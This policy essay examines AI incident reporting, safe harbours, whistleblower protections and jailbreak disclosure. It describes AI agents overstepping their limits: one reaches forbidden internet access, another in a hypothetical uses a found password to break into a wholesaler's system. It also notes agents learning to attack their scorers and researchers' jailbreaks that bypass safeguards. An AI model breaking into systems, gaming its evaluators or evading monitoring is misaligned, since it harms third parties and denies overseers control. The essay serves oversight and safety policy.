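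This act is in force only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). It has already expired twice, as Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations support this, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that long-term renewal stalled because Senator Rand Paul insisted on adding a provision about speech.

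Information that companies shared before a lapse in legal protection stays protected, but a company that discovers an attack during the lapse has to decide whether to share information without protection. AI developers would face the same problem if Congress protected them only temporarily, since protection could lapse during the weeks it can take to understand an incident. Permanent protection would be more useful to them, even if it covered less.

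Legal privilege lets a company withhold from court its confidential communications with its lawyers and some analyses that lawyers commission for a lawsuit. Most US courts hold that a company can no longer withhold such a document from plaintiffs once it has shown it to the government, so lawyers have good reason to advise against handing over a frank analysis. CIRCIA and the 2015 act remove this risk by letting a company keep its privilege when it shares information under them.

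Preserving privilege takes nothing from plaintiffs that they would otherwise have had, provided that the privilege stays narrow. A wider privilege would let companies hide ordinary engineering work by sending it through a lawyer's office. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an outside firm's report on its data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without lawsuits. An AI law should leave that reasoning intact. A developer could then give investigators its lawyers' analysis without losing privilege over it, but its logs would not become privileged just because a lawyer had collected them.

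### Who should read it first

When an independent body receives incident reports, the people who file them don't have to fear that whoever reads the report is also deciding the fine. NASA receives such reports from pilots, but the National Transportation Safety Board may be the better model for AI.

Federal law bars the use of any part of the Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident, but courts allow its investigators' factual reports. A crash victim's family can use the investigators' measurements of the wreckage, but not the Board's conclusion about what caused the crash. The airline can therefore talk to the Board without contributing to a conclusion that the family could use against it in court. The Board still publishes the full report, including the airline's name.

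Protected reporting is expensive because the government has to hire people who can read thousands of agent transcripts, and AI companies pay such people very well. The body that receives the reports may also learn of a danger that only a regulator can stop, so it needs permission to pass on urgent warnings. Developers will trust the body less if that permission is vague.

Hoefer writes that in October the White House task force put its vice chair, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process for developers to report incidents. Michael could still recommend that reports go to an independent recipient. If the Pentagon itself received them, it would have the conflict of interest that Anderson warned about two decades ago, because it is a large customer with its own uses for unrepaired flaws.

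### What people have proposed for AI

Researchers and companies had designed AI reporting schemes before the incidents of 2026, and more schemes followed. The schemes differ mostly in whether reporting is compulsory and who sees the reports.

| Proposal | Who receives the information | What protects those who share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Governments; in less detail, participating developers and outside experts | A safe harbour from liability; anonymity towards competitors | Research proposal from 2024 |
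| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | An agreement limiting how members use the information | Running since March 2025 |
| SAFE alliance | The alliance itself | Removal of names, planned but not in place by August 2026 | Draft open for comments in August 2026 |
| GovAI | Authorities, with independent investigators for serious cases | Safe harbours, tried out first in a pilot | Policy brief from September 2026 |

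*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is the oldest and most developed of these proposals. It would give the government and competitors different information. The government would see how a developer built and trained its model, while competitors would see only the risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses. Reports to competitors would leave out the developer's name where possible, but trusted officials would get the named version.

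In a voluntary system, only developers that contribute information would receive any. They could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. In a compulsory system, Kolt and colleagues would add a safe harbour and penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors to help detect it.

The deposit is clever because a developer that kept quiet about an incident would lose money even if no law required disclosure, but only if somebody found out. Limiting information to contributors makes less sense for urgent warnings. Hugging Face, for example, doesn't train models that rival OpenAI's largest, but it needed a warning more than any competitor did.

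The proposed division of facts also has a weakness, because incident reports to competitors would omit the model's training methods and data, which may be what they most need. Independent investigators could read the training records and publish the general lesson without revealing how the model was built. For example, they could report that rewarding an agent on impossible tasks teaches it to attack the scorer.

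The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, runs the only scheme in the table known to be operating. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under their agreement, they share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models, and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. They may use what they receive only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its public brief gives no examples.

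The Forum wants mandatory reporting to be limited to clearly defined, serious incidents, and near misses to be reported voluntarily. It fears that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials and make companies share less with each other. GovAI disagrees. In its brief, Zaheed Kara recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. He would also require developers to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to its operator, and show that they have fixed what went wrong.

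The events of 2026 support Kara on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic were both members of the Forum when OpenAI's staff saw an agent with forbidden internet access in May. Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement in July prompted its search for similar incidents, and neither company has mentioned an earlier private warning between them. The May incident was the kind of early sign the Forum hopes voluntary channels will catch, though one missed opportunity doesn't show that voluntary sharing always fails.

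The SAFE alliance has concentrated on evidence. (It has no connection with the SAFE AI Act, a bill that members of the House outlined in November.) More than 120 organisations back its draft, which lists nine kinds of record companies should preserve after an incident, such as the agent's instructions, its permissions, the tools it used and any human approvals. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that nobody has much reason to report under the draft, since it includes no safe harbour and no independent body to receive reports. The list would still be useful in a law that supplied both, because investigators can only use records that companies have kept.

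Insurers may also help. In SC Media, Rune Kvist-Dattani and Rajiv Dattani propose that companies share incidents anonymously when they fear liability. They cite CyberAcuView, through which insurers pool data on cyber risks. They founded AIUC, which sells standards and insurance for AI agents, so they would benefit from such a scheme. They are right, though, that an insurer sees claims from many companies and can notice a failure that each company thinks is unique to it.

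### Does protection excuse negligence?

The incidents of 2026 make it hard to sympathize with the developers. Thallam (2026) argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the test environments were faulty, not that the models outsmarted the people in charge of them, and that security standards that are years old would have prevented the failures. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) make a similar argument about Hugging Face in *EFF to Lawmakers* and want Congress to stop AI companies from taking unreasonable risks with the public's security. At a House hearing in December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said such incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people had designed the environments and supervised the runs.

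If they are right, immunity would shield companies from the consequences of leaving their systems insecure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likewise relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, to back up a framework for testing advanced models before release.

The best reply is to protect the report fully but the conduct it describes only partly. The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, proposed making software companies liable for insecure products while shielding those that develop and maintain their software securely. An AI law could reserve the largest discounts for developers that had met a published standard, such as keeping test networks closed and having a person review alarms.

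A careless developer still needs some reason to come forward, because its report is the one most likely to reveal a danger. It could get the use ban and a small discount, but no more. A developer that had knowingly run a dangerous test through an open connection would get no discount. If the failures are ordinary ones, as Thallam argues, this is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can look for open connections and unread alarms without waiting for a confession. He doesn't treat negligence as a reason to give up on reporting either, and suggests that Congress could require developers to report.

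The objection on behalf of victims is stronger. An organisation that an agent has broken into may need the developer's records to prove what happened. If a law let the developer put those records in a confidential report and then barred the report from court, others could learn from the incident, but the victim could be left unable to prove its case.

The transport rule is the right answer. The victim should get the logs and the investigators' findings of fact, but the developer's candid analysis and the investigators' opinion about the cause should stay out of the damages case. Any waiver should cover only fines. This doesn't fully satisfy the objection, because an engineer's remark that "we knew this might happen" can decide a lawsuit, and plaintiffs won't get it if she first made it to the investigators. Plaintiffs can still question her under oath and obtain any email where she said so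 at the time.

Protection may also attract useless reports. *Report Smarter, Not Harder*, by HackerOne, which runs programmes for finding software flaws, compares a broad reporting duty under CIRCIA to a fire alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast. HackerOne wants companies to report only incidents that do meaningful harm. Applying that threshold to AI would remove most of the reporting system's value, since the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June had done little harm to outsiders.

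Developers could report near misses in a short monthly list, with a standard form for each. A trivial report should earn only trivial protection. If a developer reports that an agent tried a forbidden address and a filter stopped it, that report should not protect the developer when the same agent breaks into a system the next day. Padding the list would then take staff time and gain the developer nothing. An agency can ask for less once it knows which entries are useless, but it has to see some of them first.

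Companies will try to shape the rules in their favour. In 2021 SolarWinds' chief executive suggested that companies should escape punishment for breaches they report to a single government body, according to PubKGroup's *SolarWinds CEO Suggests Congress Establish Breach Safe Harbor*. He was due to testify about his own company's part in breaches of federal agencies. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to help define what they must report.

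The companies do know things that officials don't, and a definition written without them could miss common failures or require records that nobody keeps. Lawmakers can publish the companies' comments and let others decide. They can also test every draft against known events. A definition that leaves out the Hugging Face breach, as California's does, fails that test, whatever the reasons for its wording. These steps limit the companies' influence but don't remove it, and the reply to this objection is the weakest of the four.

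### Buying candour with secrecy

Confidential reporting withholds facts from the public. This conflicts with the principle of openness, which holds that outsiders should be able to check a system's safety without relying on its maker's word. Suppose a developer reports three escapes to an agency in confidence and then advertises its agents as safe. Its customers, its investors and the organisations its agents might reach next would be exposed to the risk but know less about it than the agency.

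Confidential reporting can avoid security through obscurity if the agency makes the developer repair the fault, because the system's security then no longer depends on the fault staying secret. But the public has to trust the agency to require the repair, and an agency that wants more reports has some reason to be lenient with developers.

Public blame can also get results. Australia's cyber incident review board is not allowed to assign blame, and a commentary in Lawfare argues that this makes it harder for the board to show that an organisation made poor decisions. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had no such restriction. In 2024 it described a "cascade of security failures" at Microsoft, and shortly afterwards the company's chief executive told all staff to put security first. Microsoft might have acted anyway, since the breach had already embarrassed it, but the report made inaction much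 harder to defend.

Publishing reports without names is a good compromise for near misses. An office can wait until it has several reports of the same fault and then describe them together. Readers learn how often the fault occurs and how to correct it, and they lose little by not knowing which company had it on which day. The method fails for large incidents because, as Kolt and colleagues accept, readers could often trace them to a particular developer.

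For serious incidents, delay is more useful than anonymity. The law could keep a report confidential for 90 days and then require publication under the developer's name. By then the developer should have repaired the fault, warned the victims and corrected its first mistakes. A fixed date also prevents the secrecy from becoming permanent by default. If people outside the company need to protect themselves before the 90 days are over, they should be told earlier.

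Whether delay preserves candour depends on how much it reduces the damage from publicity. In the earlier model, silence cost a developer $4.8 million on average and the charge for reporting was $3 million. The developer would therefore report only if publicity cost it no more than $1.8 million, less than half of the $4 million it lost from an immediate public report. News of a repaired fault probably does less damage than news of an open one, but nobody has measured the difference for AI companies. If delay didn't help enough, lawmakers could lower the charge or raise the average cost of silence by having inspectors read more logs.

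### One incident from start to finish

A law could require developers to search their agents' logs every month and report control incidents and near misses to an independent board, which could investigate but not fine them. A separate regulator would set the fines. Inspectors would read a random sample of each developer's logs every year.

On 3 March a developer is training an agent to arrange deliveries on a practice system. Someone has left a server connected to the internet. The agent finds the connection, logs in to a real food wholesaler's system with a password it found online, and moves 60 deliveries. Food worth $90,000 spoils. The wholesaler assumes its own software has gone wrong.

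The monthly search finds the login on 20 March. The developer disconnects the server, stops similar training runs and locks the logs so that neither staff nor agents can change them. The next day it phones the wholesaler's security manager and sends her the password, the list of 60 changes and the relevant transcripts. She changes the password and checks for other damage.

On 23 March the board receives a two-page report. The developer says what it knows, marks the cause as uncertain, and mentions that an engineer had dismissed an alarm that went off on 27 February. The report is easier to write because nobody can use it in court. Two days later, the board tells every other developer to check for the same kind of server, without naming the developer whose server was open. One finds the same connection in its own environment and closes it.

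The board's investigators then read complete transcripts, including some they pick at random, and interview the engineer. They find that the practice system could not accept some of the deliveries, so the agent could finish its task only by going elsewhere. The developer, which had not noticed this, removes the impossible tasks, and the board tests the repaired environment in May.

Meanwhile, the regulator obtains the server settings and the alarm record directly from the developer. The normal fine for this failure is $2 million. The regulator would waive three-quarters of it for a developer that had followed the security standard, but this developer did not investigate the alarm as the standard required, so the regulator waives half and the developer pays $1 million. The developer also pays the wholesaler $90,000 for losses that the logs are enough to prove.

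The board publishes its report on 21 June, 90 days after receiving the developer's report. It names the developer and describes the open server, the dismissed alarm, the impossible tasks and the repair. It leaves out the wholesaler's name, at the wholesaler's request, and the details of how the developer now monitors its agents. The developer loses about $2 million in business because of the publicity, which brings its total cost from the incident to $3.09 million.

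Hiding the incident would have cost the developer more on average. Suppose the inspectors had a 40% chance of finding the login in their yearly sample. If they found it, the developer would have paid the full fine of $2 million, a concealment penalty of $6 million, the $90,000, and perhaps $3 million in business lost because of the cover-up. The average cost of hiding the incident is therefore 40% of $11.09 million, or about $4.4 million. If the developer had skipped the monthly search to avoid finding anything, the inspectors would have noticed the missing search records and imposed a separate fine.

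If a filter had stopped the agent on 3 March, the developer would have reported the event in one line of its monthly list and would not have been fined. The board would have published the event alongside similar cases without naming the developer. If a manager had known about the open connection and ordered the training to go ahead, the developer would have received no discount on its fine, but its report still could not have been used in court.

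In September the board asks all developers for proof that they have checked their servers. Two do not reply by the deadline, and the board publishes their names.

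## Employees and outside researchers who disclose

A developer that reports an incident pays any fine out of its revenue, but an employee who reports one may lose her salary and shares, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. Protections designed for companies do little for her, because waiving a company's fine doesn't stop the company from dismissing her.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. But an employee who sees a 10% chance of losing that much faces an expected loss of about $200,000 if she speaks, and earns nothing extra if she is right.

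Employees and outside researchers may reveal what a company would rather keep quiet. A company's own report contains what its managers have agreed to say. An employee may know that one of those managers dismissed an alarm, and an outside researcher may have found a vulnerability that the company prefers to call minor. The company has more reason to punish these disclosures than any others. But an employee may have seen only part of an incident, or may reveal a flaw that nobody has repaired, so most laws protect her only if she tells certain people.

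### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

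OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the fired employees had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a statement that Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

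Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, one of the two groups it had invited to examine the attack. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without explaining what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the company actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

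Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI fired all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

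In a joint letter, the three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site that had reported on OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

In its statements that week, OpenAI did not identify the information, the recipients or the policies involved, or say whether it had dismissed other people for the same conduct. Its treatment of other people matters because a company can dismiss a critic for a real violation that it would have forgiven in somebody else, so both accounts could be partly true. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but declined to comment on the dismissals.

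According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, OpenAI also dismissed two safety researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Employees who remember this may be quicker to believe the three, but the earlier dismissals do not help outsiders judge whether those in 2026 were justified.

The dismissals could discourage staff from speaking even if OpenAI was right to fire them. An engineer who hears that colleagues lost their jobs after talking to evaluators, but doesn't learn what they did wrong, will probably say less than the policy allows. OpenAI could keep the three cases private and still publish its rules on what staff may tell an evaluator and who must approve it. Written rules at the start would have protected both OpenAI and its staff, but according to the researchers' letter, the company was still developing its policies during the investigation.

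### Whom an employee may tell

Suppose an engineer finds that AI agents in training can reach the internet, much as an OpenAI team did in May. Nobody has been hurt, no law clearly forbids the connection, and her managers leave it open. She sends a private summary to a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The retaliation section of California's SB 53, reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not mention nonprofits, so the engineer's message is unprotected. The evaluator is not protected either, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out.

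She might not be protected even if she went to the attorney general. When no law has been broken, the section protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this may cover most safety staff, but a court may have to decide. The section excludes contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this by the same threshold that limits the state's reporting rules, so a risk of 49 deaths would fall short. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger to one person.

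The engineer is much better protected if she reasonably believes that her employer has broken the law. That protection covers any employee who reports the violation to the government or to a manager. For example, she could report that a large developer was not following its own published safety framework, or had misled the public about catastrophic risks.

An event that seems lawful at first may also turn out to be unlawful. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and broke a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). These are allegations, but an employee who had taken similar facts to the attorney general before the suit could argue that she reasonably believed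 they revealed a violation.

SB 53 also makes it easier for a dismissed employee to prove her case. She has to show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

If California law governs Korbak's contract, the section probably doesn't protect what he told METR. It might protect the warnings he says he gave inside the company, if he gave them to someone with authority over him and reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger. OpenAI would then have to give a court the details it left out of its October statements.

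The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so most of the deterrence has to come from employees' lawsuits.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would also cover contractors and former employees. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. An employee who won would get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could force her into arbitration first.

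The bill would therefore protect the engineer if she told a regulator or a member of Congress that her managers had left a dangerous connection open. Her case would be weaker if they had closed the connection but kept quiet about it, because closing it might count as an appropriate response to the danger. The bill still wouldn't protect her message to the nonprofit, since it lists no outside groups either.

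The bill had not passed by early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, had tried to pass it quickly in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Sayidali and colleagues report that he and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

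The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might face retaliation at work. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe there has been a breach, and a breach can include conduct that follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. An engineer in Paris might therefore be protected for reporting an internal test, even though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests.

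The EU Whistleblower Directive protects an engineer who reports inside the company or to an authority. It also protects her if she goes public because the authority failed to act in time, or because she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. A private message to a nonprofit is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so she could have more protection for posting the facts online than for sharing them privately with an expert who would keep them from attackers. National laws can go further than the directive, but she would need a lawyer to tell her whether hers does.

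British law offers a way to fill this gap. It protects workers who tell certain approved recipients about dangers to anyone's health or safety. For child welfare, these recipients include a charity, the NSPCC. An AI law could approve outside evaluators in the same way, if they agreed to store details of unfixed flaws securely, protect trade secrets and pass urgent warnings to the authorities. The government would have to decide which groups qualify, and developers would probably lobby over the list. But evaluators may understand a warning about AI agents better than a state agency that has yet to hire its own experts.

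### What outside researchers risk

Outside researchers depend on a developer for access to the model, though mostly not for a salary. They may be breaking the developer's rules or the law by looking for flaws.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies more easily to a person who deliberately probes a company's server without permission than to an agent acting without instructions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the act by misusing a database he was entitled to search. A researcher who types forbidden prompts into her own account is therefore probably not committing a crime under the act, though the Court left open how far contracts can limit access. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover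 someone who studies whether a model gives dangerous advice, because dangerous advice is not obviously a security flaw.

Testing agents carries a risk that earlier researchers seldom faced. If an agent breaks into someone else's computer during a researcher's test, the agent's developer can't grant permission afterward, because the developer doesn't own the computer.

Developers can use their terms of service to penalize researchers who never break into a server. Researchers often study jailbreaks, which are prompts or other techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. Looking for them usually breaks the developer's usage policy, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). The developer can then close the researcher's account without going to court. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after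 he showed that it would produce close copies of film stills.

Researchers can avoid some of these risks by joining a developer's bug bounty programme, but they may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic require one for their programmes on jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's agreement bars them from revealing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the others.

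Several other developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply. A company may have a legal motive to ignore such messages, because a record that it knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

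### From promises not to sue to a clearing house

In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. Under a technical safe harbour, they would also promise not to close those researchers' accounts. Many developers already gave chosen researchers special access, but the paper argued this was no substitute, because a company could pick people unlikely to embarrass it.

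A promise not to sue helps only if somebody reads the report. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed combining legal safe harbours with standard forms for reporting flaws, programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, and a way to send reports to every affected company. The last of these would help when a finder doesn't know which of several companies to tell, a problem Bieringer and colleagues described.

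In January 2026, HackerOne turned part of the safe harbour idea into a standard commitment. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, companies that adopt HackerOne's framework agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

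The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who tests an agent in a company's customer service software would also need to know whose model it runs on and whether that developer has adopted the framework. If the agent enters a third party's server, the promise of support may help with the researcher's legal costs, but it can't stop the server's owner from suing.

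In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed changes in two stages in the magazine AI Frontiers. Developers would immediately open year-round channels for reporting jailbreaks, publish the criteria they use to judge severity, and share jailbreaks and fixes with one another. Non-disclosure agreements could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could tell governments and other affected developers what they had found, and could describe their work in general terms after the jailbreak was fixed or a set period had passed.

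Later, an independent clearing house would receive the reports. It would check each researcher's identity, judge the severity, and warn all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to make repairs. Researchers could then publish under their own names and receive a payment funded by the developers. The clearing house would publish statistics on how long repairs took.

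The CERT Coordination Center has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore it.

Bargury objected to private reporting for prompt injection, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that developers can usually fix a jailbreak and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Companies that use agents can limit their own exposure to prompt injection, whereas people threatened by a weapon built with a jailbroken model can't do anything comparable. It therefore makes sense to report a jailbreak to the developer first.

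Many jailbreaks would not stay secret for long even if nobody disclosed them. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of broadly effective jailbreaks in two of four advanced models by combining simple, public techniques. Attackers can combine the same techniques, so the chance of rediscovery is probably high, whereas Rescorla's case against disclosure depended on it being low.

The clearing house's collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and the clearing house may hesitate to embarrass developers if it relies on them for bounty money. A levy set by law would therefore be safer than voluntary contributions. Congress is considering a voluntary federal programme for collecting reports of AI flaws, but the House Science Committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, mentions no protection for people who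 file reports.

### Why developers want confidentiality

Developers say they need confidentiality for security, and they are often right until the flaw is fixed. Once a developer has fixed a jailbreak, security doesn't justify forbidding a researcher to mention that it existed.

Anthropic already runs a more open channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks on or through its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, warn other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from its programme for weapons jailbreaks to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities. The company could reply that a leaked weapons jailbreak may do more permanent damage. That would be a poor reason for a ban with no end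 date, though it could well justify withholding prompts for longer.

Trade secrets are another concern. Outside evaluators can protect most of them by letting the developer remove them from reports, as METR and Redwood's investigators did. This is harder when the secret itself creates the risk. For example, a new design might be commercially valuable but make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and nobody could assess that risk without knowing about the design. A regulator or approved evaluator should then see the design, while the public learns only about the risk.

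OpenAI's best argument, made by its research leaders, is that the company can't do its work without a high degree of trust. This is plausible, because executives who expect colleagues to pass on whatever they read may write less down and keep safety staff out of important meetings. Employees would then know less about the incidents they are supposed to prevent.

But evaluators also need staff to trust them. At OpenAI, the outside investigators received a much larger set of transcripts only after they noticed gaps in the first set. Staff who fear saying too much are unlikely to point out such gaps. A developer can forbid employees from copying unrelated commercial files and still let them answer an evaluator's questions fully.

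### Which disclosures each arrangement protects

The table covers disclosures made outside the company. The Whistleblower Protection Act in the second row is still a bill, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's scheme is only a proposal.

| Arrangement | Whom it protects | Telling the authorities | Telling an outside group or another developer in confidence | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees | Legal violations; for some safety staff, catastrophic dangers too | Not protected | Not protected |
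| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Legal violations and neglected dangers | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | Probably not protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger |
| HackerOne's framework | Researchers testing an adopter's own systems | Depends on the adopter's programme | Depends on the adopter's programme | Depends on the adopter's programme |
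| Weapons bug bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Researchers whom the company accepts | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal | Outside researchers | Allowed | Allowed for other affected developers | Allowed in general terms after a repair or fixed period |

None of the three laws clearly protects an employee who confides in an outside safety group. Developers could fix part of this by contract before lawmakers act. A developer that invites evaluators in could promise in the agreement not to punish any employee for truthfully answering questions within the agreed scope. The agreement could also give the evaluators the right to say publicly if the developer breaks that promise. METR and Redwood's investigators already had a similar right over OpenAI's redactions. Extending it to the treatment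 of employees would put little burden on a developer that keeps its promise.
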